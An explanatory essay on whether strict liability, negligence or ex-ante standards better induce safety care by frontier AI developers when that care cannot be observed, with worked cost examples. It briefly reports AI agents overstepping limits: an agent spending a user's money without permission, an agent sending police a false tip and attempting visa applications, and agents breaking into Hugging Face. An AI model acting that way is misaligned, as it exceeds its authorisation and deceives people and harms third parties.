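# Liability versus Ex-Ante Standards When AI Developers' Care Cannot Be Observed

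## Standards set before harm and liability imposed after it

Governments have two main legal ways to make a dangerous activity safer. They can set rules for conduct and send inspectors to check, or they can wait until harm occurs and make whoever caused it pay. Most industries are subject to some of each. A chemical plant, for example, has to pass inspections and also pay its neighbours if it poisons their well.

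Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are hard to inspect because outsiders can see only part of what they do to keep their models safe. Economists who study the law argue that a company that knows it will pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them whether or not anyone is watching. How well this argument applies to AI now matters in practice in the United States, where the Trump administration favours existing liability law over new AI rules, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

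Payment after harm is mostly governed by tort law, the branch of civil law that lets victims recover losses from the person or company that caused them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the examples of a driver who hits someone, a polluter, and a drug maker whose product causes a bad reaction. The victim needs no contract with the injurer (the party that caused the harm). If the suit succeeds, the injurer must pay damages, normally equal to the loss. This compensates the victim and shows everyone else who creates the same risk what it could cost them. Economists consider the resulting incentive to be careful more important than the compensation. Shavell's 2008 encyclopedia entry, also titled *Liability for Accidents*, notes that ordinary insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than lawsuits do, so if nobody needed the incentive,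 it would be better to replace liability with insurance.

It is unsettled how much of this body of law applies to AI companies. Haykel (2025) collected some early incidents in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong advice about fares, though the defendant was the business using the chatbot. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service that falls outside the usual product liability rules. The makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash. Eastland found legal experts still unsure whether the developer or the business that deployed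 an AI agent pays for the damage it does, and how careful each has to be.

### The vocabulary of accident law

Care is anything a developer does or spends to make harm less likely or less severe. For example, before releasing a model, a developer might pay specialists to spend another month trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. Activity level is how much of the risky activity someone does. A company that trains six models a year instead of three doubles its activity level, even if it tests each one just as carefully. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a 1% chance of a $1 million spill is an expected harm of $10,000.

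An ex-ante standard is a rule that requires certain conduct before any harm occurs and is enforced by inspections or penalties. Examples include a law that makes factories install smoke arrestors and California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Ex-post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Its two main forms are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires, so a driver who kept to the speed limit and watched the road owes nothing to a pedestrian who ran out from behind a van. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however much care they took, so a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall pays for the damage even if its engineers did everything right. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability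 mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss and cannot see how much care is taken. A shop owner with full fire insurance may put off fixing the wiring if the insurer never inspects it, but still has some reason to fix it because a fire could injure them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), moral hazard is typically greater when the insured harm falls on other people, because those who risk hurting themselves always have some reason to be careful that insurance payments cannot remove. Much of the harm that a frontier developer could cause would fall on strangers.

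### Why so much of a developer's care is hidden

A company can show that it ran a test, and anyone can check that it published a safety document. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how hard the staff looked for failures, what they decided not to test, or whether the best engineers went to the safety team or the product team. These things may well matter more. A red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) that gives up after two days and one that keeps at it for two months can both truthfully report that they tested the model and found nothing.

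*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviews what outsiders could learn about frontier developers as of December 2025. Published results rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Most outside evaluators get the same access to a model as an ordinary user. Their assessments cover a system at one point in time, and companies often update it afterwards without giving outsiders the access to reassess it. Evaluators also spend most of their effort on what models can do, and comparatively little on the company's decision-making or safety culture.

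Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited public knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires this. A detailed description of a safeguard can also help people get past it. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may also be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to weak safeguards, which are the results an outsider would most want. Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not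 make theirs available even to the businesses that build on their models.

Standards and liability matter because we cannot assume that developers will take the right amount of care without them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer deciding whether its own model is safe enough to release is also racing competitors to release it, and that its safety teams can come under pressure to test less or sign off early. The market may not correct for this, because a careless company can make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less.

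Better access would let auditors observe some of the care that is now hidden. The same paper proposes four levels of audit. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system with limited internal information. At the second, they spend at least months, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff across several departments. At the two highest levels, auditors would work for years with authority to examine anything, but as of January 2026 the necessary techniques and organisations did not exist. Auditors at the lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. They can also assess a product correctly but miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally.

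Auditing makes more of a developer's care observable, perhaps much more, but a good deal remains unobservable. When auditors rerun a sample of tests, they establish that the company ran those tests as described, but they learn much less about the tests that nobody ran.

### Care that nobody sees and care that nobody can prove

Suppose an auditor spends three months inside a company and becomes convinced that its testing was half-hearted. Having observed the poor care, the auditor would still find it difficult to prove to a judge, because there is no agreed measure of how hard a red team should try, and the company can bring its own experts to testify that two weeks of testing was enough.

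*Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes actions that the other party cannot observe, which is the setting for moral hazard, from actions that nobody can describe and verify to a third party such as a court. Shavell's example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror belongs in the first group, since usually nobody else is there to notice.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that the contract cannot usefully define "pure". Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. Both sides can see what is in the coal, but the mine may still be entitled to deliver it because the contract does not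 mention ash. A regulator drafting a standard for AI developers faces a similar problem. It has to name the tests that matter before anyone knows which ones will, and an inspector who later notices a bad practice that the standard does not cover may have no grounds to act.

Giving auditors more access helps with care that nobody sees, but it does little for care that people can see and cannot prove. Proving that care requires agreed measures, which take years to develop and may go out of date as the models change. An ex-ante standard can enforce only verifiable care, meaning care that someone can prove to an outsider such as a regulator, a court or an insurer. For the rest, the usual advice from contract theory is to offer an incentive that makes people choose the behaviour themselves, such as making them pay for the harm they cause, instead of trying to dictate it.

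### Shavell's four determinants

The choice between liability and a standard depends on more than what inspectors can see. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four factors that should decide it: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought that legal systems had got the division broadly right, leaving the typical accident between private parties mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the developer knows far more about the risk than the state does, as in a typical accident, but the harm could be huge and widely spread, as with pollution.

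A regulator that knew all the risks and the costs of precautions could simply order the right ones. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyzes what happens when a regulator cannot tell a risky firm from a safe one. The regulator then has to set one standard for all firms, and the best it can do is require the level of care that would suit a firm of average risk. This makes safer firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Under liability, each firm can adjust its care to its own circumstances, provided it understands them. AI developers know their own models and shortcuts better than any official does, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that developers can fully anticipate the risks of what they build, so developers may not know enough for the threat of liability to steer them well.

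The next two determinants, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, weaken liability in the same way, and the 1983 model puts them into one expression. Let p be the probability of an accident, h the harm it would cause, q the chance that the victim sues, and y everything the firm owns. The expected harm is p × h. A firm that must pay for whatever harm it causes expects to pay only

p × q × min(h, y),

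where min(h, y) means the smaller of the two, because no court can collect more than the firm has. Go back to the 1% chance of a $1 million spill, and suppose the firm has assets of $100,000 and an even chance of escaping suit. The expected harm is $10,000, while the firm's expected bill is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $500. It has one twentieth of the financial reason to be careful that it ought to have. Neither problem affects a standard in this way, since a firm has to meet the standard before it starts, however poor it is and however hard its accidents would be to trace.

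Even a very large AI developer might be unable to pay for the worst harms its models could cause. An injurer that cannot pay in full is called judgment-proof, and Shavell stresses that large firms can be judgment-proof too if they can do enough damage.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on what victims can find out. People who breathe in an odourless carcinogen may never learn that anyone has harmed them, and when harm is spread thinly or hard to trace to its source, victims may not sue. Similarly, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to discover which AI model the attacker used, or to show that its developer contributed to the harm.

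On administrative cost, liability has an advantage when accidents are rare, because nobody pays lawyers until harm has occurred, while a regulator has to keep inspecting even in years when nothing happens. But lawsuits are expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites put their cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspection can also be cheap if the thing to check is simple, like the height of a smokestack. The closest equivalent in AI is checking that a company has published a document, which costs little but gives the regulator little information. Anything deeper takes a team of auditors months, although there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit. It is unclear whether auditing each of them in depth every year would cost more than litigating the accidents that do happen.

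## How strict liability can induce care that nobody has to verify

Under strict liability, a court has to determine how much harm occurred and who caused it, but not how careful the developer was. The developer decides how much to spend on care. Economists have a short proof that, under certain assumptions, it will choose the level of care that is best for society. Shavell traces the result to a 1973 paper by the economist John Brown.

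### The developer's costs and society's costs

Let x be the money a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident when it spends that much, and L the loss an accident would cause. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of the care, x, and the expected harm, p(x) × L. The best level of care is therefore the one that makes

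x + p(x)L

as small as possible. If the developer spends less than this, it leaves out precautions that would have prevented more harm than they cost. If it spends more, the last precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

A developer that never pays for accidents saves the most money by spending nothing on care, unless an accident would also hurt its own property or reputation. Under strict liability, it pays x for care and L whenever it causes an accident, so its average cost is x + p(x)L. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so a developer trying only to save itself money will choose the x that minimises it.

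Nobody except the developer has to know x or p(x) for this to work. Shavell adds that the result still holds if care has many components, and if it makes accidents less severe as well as less frequent. A developer might divide its safety budget among red-teaming, security, monitoring and waiting a few more months before release. Under strict liability, each of these precautions lowers the developer's expected liability according to the harm it prevents, even if a court could never observe it.

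*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) applies this reasoning to frontier developers. Weil, a law professor, thinks they take too little care mainly because other people bear most of the risk, and that liability deals with this directly. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for safety measures nobody has thought of yet, whereas a regulator can usually require only established ones. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe.

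A government could try to get the same effect by taxing risk, which would make developers pay in advance. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, explains why this approach suits AI less well. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can tax it by the ton, but a flood victim could never work out whose emissions to sue over. With AI, two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and no one can measure the difference well enough to tax it. But when AI does harm somebody, there is usually a particular model and company behind it.

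### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a model that could cause a $1 billion accident, and the developer can choose among four levels of annual spending on care.

| Yearly care ($ million) | Probability of an accident | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 6% | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 3% | 30 | 70 |

The first $10 million of care prevents $40 million of expected harm, and the next $10 million prevents another $20 million. Going from $20 million to $40 million prevents only $10 million more, half of what the extra care costs. So $20 million is the best amount, and a strictly liable developer will choose it because the last column is also the developer's own average cost.

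Now suppose that only the first $10 million is verifiable care. It might pay for a standard set of tests and for security measures that an inspector can check. The second $10 million might go on keeping the red team at work after it has stopped finding easy failures, and on moving good engineers to it from the product team. A regulator can enforce the first part and has to stop there. If the developer does only what the rule requires, the total cost is $70 million a year, which is $30 million better than no rule at all and $10 million worse than strict liability. (Negligence doesn't obviously help, since a court would have to judge the same care that the inspector could not verify.)

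The regulator could not guarantee a lower risk of an accident by ordering the developer to spend $20 million and then checking its accounts. The amount spent is easy to verify only because it gives an outsider so little information. The developer could comply by relabelling some ordinary product work as safety research, and the probability of an accident would stay at 6%.

Under strict liability, a developer that spends the right $20 million on care still has a 4% chance each year of an accident, and when one happens it owes $1 billion despite having done nothing wrong. Many people find this unfair, but the argument depends on it. If the developer could avoid paying by persuading a court that it had been careful, it would have a reason to spend on care that is easy to demonstrate and less reason to spend on the rest.

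### How much of the activity to do

So far the developer has run only one model, but it must also decide whether to run more, and it can be careful with each model and still run too many. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that strict liability also leads the developer to run the right number, while negligence does not.

Suppose the figures in the table are one model's costs for one year, and a second model would earn $50 million a year before the costs of care and harm. At the best level of care, the second model would need $20 million of precautions and cause $40 million of expected harm, so society would lose $10 million a year. A strictly liable developer would bear the full $60 million and would not go ahead with the model. Under negligence, even if a court could enforce all $20 million of care, a developer that complied would owe nothing for the accidents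 that still happened, so it would make a $30 million profit and go ahead.

In general, a strictly liable injurer expands its activity until one more unit brings in only x + p(x)L. Under negligence it continues until one more unit brings in only x, so the gap grows with the expected harm that remains after proper care. In Shavell's example, careful drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit will go for a drive on a whim. For businesses, the effect works through prices. If taxi firms have to pay for all the accidents they cause, they raise fares to cover them, and people stop taking rides they value at less than the full cost. The developer of a strictly liable AI model would similarly charge more for access, and customers with trivial uses for it might drop out.

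Courts could include the level of activity in the standard of care, but they rarely do. Shavell thinks this is because they would have to decide how many miles someone ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. It would be at least as hard for a judge to decide how many models a company ought to train. I would not expect strict liability to stop a company's flagship model, which may earn billions of dollars, unless the expected harm were also in the billions. It would matter more for marginal projects, like a risky extra feature that few customers want.

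Victims can sometimes influence the risk, although the analysis so far assumes they can't. A hospital that expects full compensation for any attack, for example, has less reason to patch known holes in its software. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to victims who failed to take reasonable care. This makes victims careful but still gives them no reason to cut back on activities that expose them to harm. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on losses and care can get both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The problem is probably small when AI harms strangers going about their ordinary lives, since few of them could do much to avoid the harm.

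### What has to be true for the result to hold

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the idealised conditions that economists assume when they derive results like this one, including perfect information, perfect rationality and courts that work as intended. For a strictly liable developer, these conditions amount to five assumptions.

For strict liability to induce care, two conditions familiar from Shavell's 1983 model have to hold. Someone has to detect the harm and trace it to the developer, and the developer has to be able to pay. Damages also have to equal the loss. Finally, the developer has to estimate the risk well and act on expected cost, treating a 4% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to losing $40 million for certain.

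In the example, the developer makes the right choice, spending $20 million on care, as long as it expects to pay between $500 million and $2 billion for an accident. If it expects to pay between $250 million and $500 million, it spends only $10 million, the level that a regulator could have enforced anyway. Below $250 million it spends nothing, and above $2 billion it wastes money by spending $40 million. The range that leads to the right choice is this wide partly because the developer has only four options. If it could adjust its care a dollar at a time, any shortfall in damages would reduce care a little.

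Damages can fall short of the harm even when the victims win. According to AXRP's interview, American awards for deaths mostly leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, so they tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million that regulators use as the value of a life. Some harms may bring no damages at all. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) doubts that anyone could sue successfully over AI systems used to spread misinformation or interfere with an election. Lawsuits also add to the cost of an accident. A developer pays its own lawyers, but according to Shavell, it will take slightly too little care unless it also has to pay what the case costs the victims and the courts.

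The assumption that a company acts on expected cost can fail in either direction. A risk-averse company, which would pay more than $40 million to avoid a 4% chance of a $1 billion bill, may spend too much on care or give up activities that are worth their risk. Shavell found that if such a company cannot buy insurance, the best level of damages is somewhat below the harm. Large firms usually come close to acting on expected cost, but frontier developers might be an exception. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a firm fighting to survive has more to fear from its competitors than from rare liabilities. A company that expects to go out of business next year if it releases late will give little weight to an accident that might happen in ten years.

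### Developers that misjudge the risk

Under strict liability, a developer minimises x + p(x)L using its own estimate of p(x). If that estimate is wrong, the developer will choose the wrong level of care.

Suppose the developer in the example believes every probability is 40% of its true value. It thinks the four options will cost it $40 million, $34 million, $36 million and $52 million, so it spends $10 million. The total cost to society is $70 million, the same as under the regulator's standard. If the developer thinks the risk is a fifth of its true size, it spends nothing and the total cost is $100 million, so an enforceable standard would have been better.

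Not every kind of optimism has this effect. Suppose a developer believes all four probabilities are two percentage points lower than they are, at 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. It still chooses $20 million, because it is right about how much each precaution would help. But it will run too many models, because it counts only half of the harm that each one causes. In a formal model, *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2024) distinguishes being too optimistic about the risk from being too optimistic about what precautions achieve. An injurer's choice of care depends on how much it thinks the next precaution will reduce the risk, so a developer convinced that its standard tests catch nearly everything will stop after running them.

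There are reasons to expect developers to be optimistic. Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, discuss two biases that weaken the effect of tort law: most people think they are better than average, and most don't fully correct for this because they think they are less biased than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, adds some reasons specific to this industry. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident, and venture capitalists reward them for taking large risks. The company most willing to race ahead with a dangerous system may be the one that most underestimated the danger, much as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value (the winner's curse). Companies also can't learn from rare catastrophes the way they learn from accidents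 that happen every week.

However, some AI company leaders give estimates that don't sound optimistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying the world as high as 20%. If these people mean what they say, their companies are taking the risk knowingly, and the problem is that others would bear most of the loss, which liability is meant to correct. But the numbers may not mean very much. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The estimates are also for AI as a whole, and someone can be very worried about AI in general and still think their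 own company's model is fine. To choose its level of care, a developer has to know how likely its own next model is to cause an accident, and how much another month of testing would reduce that likelihood.

The developers also disagree with each other, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell who is right. Collecting enough might take a long time, since it could even for car crashes, a familiar kind of accident that people know how to count. Franzoni cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to cover billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, which could take hundreds of years at the pace of the time.

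Franzoni proposes setting damages above the harm when the injurer is optimistic. This is partly for insurance reasons, since victims who think an accident is likely place a high value on a promise of extra compensation, while an injurer who thinks it is unlikely expects the promise to cost little. In the example, higher damages would also correct the level of care. A developer that thinks the risk is only 40% of its true level would take the right amount of care if it expected to pay $2.5 billion for a $1 billion accident. But a court would have to know how wrong the developer was to choose the multiple, and no multiple works on a developer that thinks the risk is zero. Franzoni also warns that very large awards could push an injurer to spend more on precautions than even the most favourable beliefs about those precautions would justify.

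Weil accepts that liability alone would have little effect on a company that doesn't believe in the danger. The example in the AXRP interview was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, rejected the idea that AI threatens human survival. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that they also have to convince an insurer, which is likely to be more cautious. Weil also argues that uncertainty about the risk is a bigger problem for regulators, who need to know both how large the danger is and what to do about it.

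I think this last argument is right about care that nobody has worked out how to specify, but less convincing about care that people already understand. A regulator who knows that the first $10 million of precautions is worthwhile can require it of every developer, even one that considers the whole subject science fiction. Some accidents would also happen under either system. As Weil concedes, better incentives would not prevent harm from a model that looked safe on all the evidence available to anyone.

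### Safety research that also protects rivals' customers

Even if all five assumptions held, developers would spend too little on one important kind of care, research that also makes other companies' models safer.

Suppose there are four developers like the one in the example. One of them could spend $15 million on a project to find a better way of detecting when a model is deceiving its users. If it works, each of the four could use the method to reduce its expected harm by $10 million. The project would save society $40 million, but the developer paying for it would reduce its own liability by only $10 million, so it would turn the project down. The other three would do the same, so the research wouldn't happen even though every developer pays in full for the harm it causes.

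This is a public good. Two companies can use the same idea without either having less of it, and once the idea is known it is hard to stop others from using it. Weil puts this first among the limits of liability, and argues that prizes and subsidies would be better tools, with some continued help from philanthropy. A company might try to keep its discovery secret or sell it to the others. Secrecy would make the problem worse, and strict liability could encourage it, because a company that can prevent accidents its rivals can't will have lower costs.

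How much this matters depends on the kind of research needed. A lot of safety work improves established methods on a company's own models, and a strictly liable developer has good reason to pay for that. It has a better reason than it would under negligence, because firms will invest too little in safety research if courts don't count it as part of reasonable care, as Shavell pointed out in 1980. The more serious gap is in exploratory research, which is expensive at the start, often fails, and tends to spread to everyone when it succeeds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts an undersupply of this kind of research in particular, and many experts think more capable systems will need it because refining current methods won't be enough.

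Something similar can happen between a developer and the businesses that build on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose customer service chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer model benefits all of the agencies, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may invest too little. Tsoy finds much the same result when the provider is liable for the accidents. The analysis covers everyday errors and not catastrophes, but the provider's difficulty is like that of the company with the $15 million project, because in both cases a large part of the benefit goes to someone else.

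## How courts judge care under negligence, and proposals to make AI developers strictly liable

Under negligence, a court has to decide how careful the developer was, so hidden care becomes a problem again.

### The line between careful and careless

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault for leaving out a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Economists apply the formula one precaution at a time, comparing the cost of each with the expected harm it would prevent.

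In the worked example, the second $10 million of care passes Hand's test and the next $20 million fails it, so a court that could see everything would require $20 million of care. The developer would spend exactly that, because it would then owe nothing for any accidents that still happened.

But suppose the court can verify only the first $10 million a developer spends on care. A developer that spends this much can show the court its standard tests and security measures, and it wins because the victim cannot prove that the red team gave up early. Another $10 million would cut the chance of an accident from 6% to 4%, but it wouldn't save the developer any money, since the developer doesn't pay for accidents either way. So it spends only $10 million, just as it would under the regulator's standard.

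Courts also rarely ask whether someone should have gone ahead with an activity at all. In the 2024 magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects this to protect AI developers. If a developer runs all the usual tests and someone then gets around the safeguards to carry out a huge internet scam, the developer probably isn't liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Sometimes taking care would have meant waiting for better safeguards, and a negligence court may never consider that.

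### What a court can find out after an accident

In practice, a court often sees more than an inspector would, although the discussion so far has assumed that it sees no more. In an American lawsuit, each side can force the other to hand over documents and can question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. An inspector might read the red team's final report, but a victim's lawyer might also read the messages in which the team asked for another month and a manager refused.

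The court also knows what went wrong. A regulator has to name the important tests in advance, like the power plant trying to define pure coal. After an accident, a court can ask whether anybody tested for that particular failure, whether an employee warned about it, and what it would have cost to fix. It can therefore judge some care that nobody could have written into a standard.

Frontier developers keep records that could help courts judge their care. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company seems to have found the incidents months later, while reviewing logs of its agents' actions (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). State officials evidently expect such records to be useful. In July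 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and more than a dozen state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

Discovery doesn't have to be very reliable to change what the developer does. Let r be the chance that, after an accident, the court finds out that the developer spent only $10 million, and assume for now that it never blames a developer that spent $20 million. By spending $10 million, the developer expects to pay damages of

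6% × r × $1 billion = $60 million × r.

Spending the extra $10 million on care removes this liability, so it is worth spending if r is more than one in six. The threshold is this low because a developer found negligent pays for the whole accident, even though most of the risk would have remained if it had been careful.

The victim's burden of proving causation makes this much less favourable. Raising care from $10 million to $20 million cuts the risk from 6% to 4%, which prevents only a third of the accidents. If the court could identify those accidents and awarded damages only for them, the developer's expected damages would drop to $20 million × r. The court would then have to detect the missing care more than half the time for expected damages to exceed the $10 million saved. In practice, it would be very hard to prove that a skipped month of testing would have found the flaw that caused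 the accident.

Developers can also adapt to discovery by writing less down or testing less. A company that runs an extra test and finds a problem has created evidence that it knew about the danger. If it then releases the model with a partial fix, it may be worse off in court than if it had not run the test. Under strict liability, the test result wouldn't change what the company owes, so it would have no legal reason to avoid testing.

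Victims who don't know that AI harmed them won't sue, so they never reach discovery. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, suggests in *Liability rules and standards* that records made for accountability could give them some of the information they need to sue.

### Judging care when nobody agrees what it should be

Even a court with every document has to compare what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts can judge a driver against speed limits and a century of cases, but Eastland reported that there are few precedents for AI agents. In a 2024 letter that Weil quotes, Anthropic told California legislators that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research".

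Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable care. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing their barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most of the industry didn't carry them either, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that every frontier developer tests too little. It would need a good reason, though, and few precautions for frontier AI are as cheap, familiar and obviously useful as radios were for tugboats.

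An unsettled standard can lead developers to take too little care or too much. Suppose the verdict does not depend on the hidden part of care, and any developer that has spent at least $10 million has a 30% chance of losing after an accident. Spending $10 million then costs the developer $28 million on average, including damages, while spending $20 million costs it $32 million. It spends $10 million, although the right amount is $20 million. Now suppose that courts are suspicious and that extra spending helps to persuade them. The chance of losing is 90% for a developer that spent $10 million, 60% for one that spent $20 million and zero for one that spent $40 million. The average costs are now $64 million, $44 million and $40 million, so the developer spends $40 million, which is too much. It would probably spend much of this on whatever is most likely to impress a court.

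The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed by Axios, accepts that emerging norms make it harder for victims to show negligence, but thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. This seems plausible for precautions that become standard over time, but less so for the first company to face a new danger, when the court has no norm to apply.

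Courts can sometimes infer fault from an accident without examining how the developer built its product. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, from which a court can infer that somebody was at fault. This inference works well because a properly designed car almost never runs a red light, but it becomes unreliable if careful developers have accidents too. Suppose half of developers are careless, spending $10 million on safety and having a 6% accident rate, while the other half spend $20 million and have a 4% rate. An accident then raises the probability that a developer was careless from 50% to only 60%. A court that inferred negligence from every accident would in effect be applying strict liability, and would find four careful developers negligent for every six careless ones.

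### American law as it stands

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer published by RAND in 2024, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey thought that developers already faced substantial liability under ordinary tort law, and that falling short of the industry's leading safety practices increased it. But it was very uncertain how courts would apply the old rules to AI, and the answer could differ from state to state. Plaintiffs have since filed more cases, including about a dozen alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms, but the uncertainty remains.

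Weil considered negligence the only route to liability that was clearly open. One of the two other candidates is product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. It is often called strict because the victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but the victim must still show a defect. When the complaint is about the design, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Deciding this takes much the same evidence as deciding whether the developer was careful, and the developer holds much of that evidence.

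Victims also have to establish that an AI model is a product at all. Courts are still unsure, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and has drafted a bill to settle the question. There has been some movement towards treating models as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses, the judge allowed a product liability claim against the developer of a chatbot to go ahead. This let the family argue its case, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective. (The European Union has settled the matter by statute, with a directive that covers defective software from December 2026.)

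The remaining option is the strict liability that courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting rock or keeping a tiger. Weil describes these activities as uncommon and able to create large risks to others even when people take care, and argues that courts should add frontier AI development to them. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, reached the same view after the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

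Calo thinks courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The traditional test supports Calo's prediction. The second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, told judges to consider whether an activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community, and whether it is in common use. Millions of people use chatbots every day, and most find them useful. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the relevant activity is training the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies do. Much may depend on whether a judge thinks the case is about using chatbots or training those models.

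Calo is predicting what judges will do, while Weil is arguing about what they should do and accepts that negligence is the clearer route for now. Calo's seems the safer prediction, because American judges have applied the strict liability rule mostly to a short list of physical hazards, and extending it to a popular new technology would be a big step for a single trial court.

Even if courts eventually adopt strict liability, as Weil proposes, they may do so only after a disaster, when the developer can be made to pay but it is too late to change how much care it took. Developers choose their care according to the rule they expect. In the worked example, a developer that thinks there is a 30% chance of strict liability, and otherwise expects to win, will spend only $10 million on care. It will spend $20 million only if it thinks the chance is more than 50%. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a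 Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore discusses legislation that would credibly announce the rule before the first case.

### The administration's preference for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI's creators responsible for what they build. President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

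Bessent's statement summarizes the economic case for strict liability well, but existing law mostly doesn't work that way. A developer that can show it took reasonable care usually doesn't pay for harm its system causes. If the administration relies on current negligence law, developers will have a legal incentive to take only the precautions whose absence victims can prove, including with evidence from discovery. Giving them an incentive to take other precautions would require a new liability statute from Congress or the states, which would also be a new rule.

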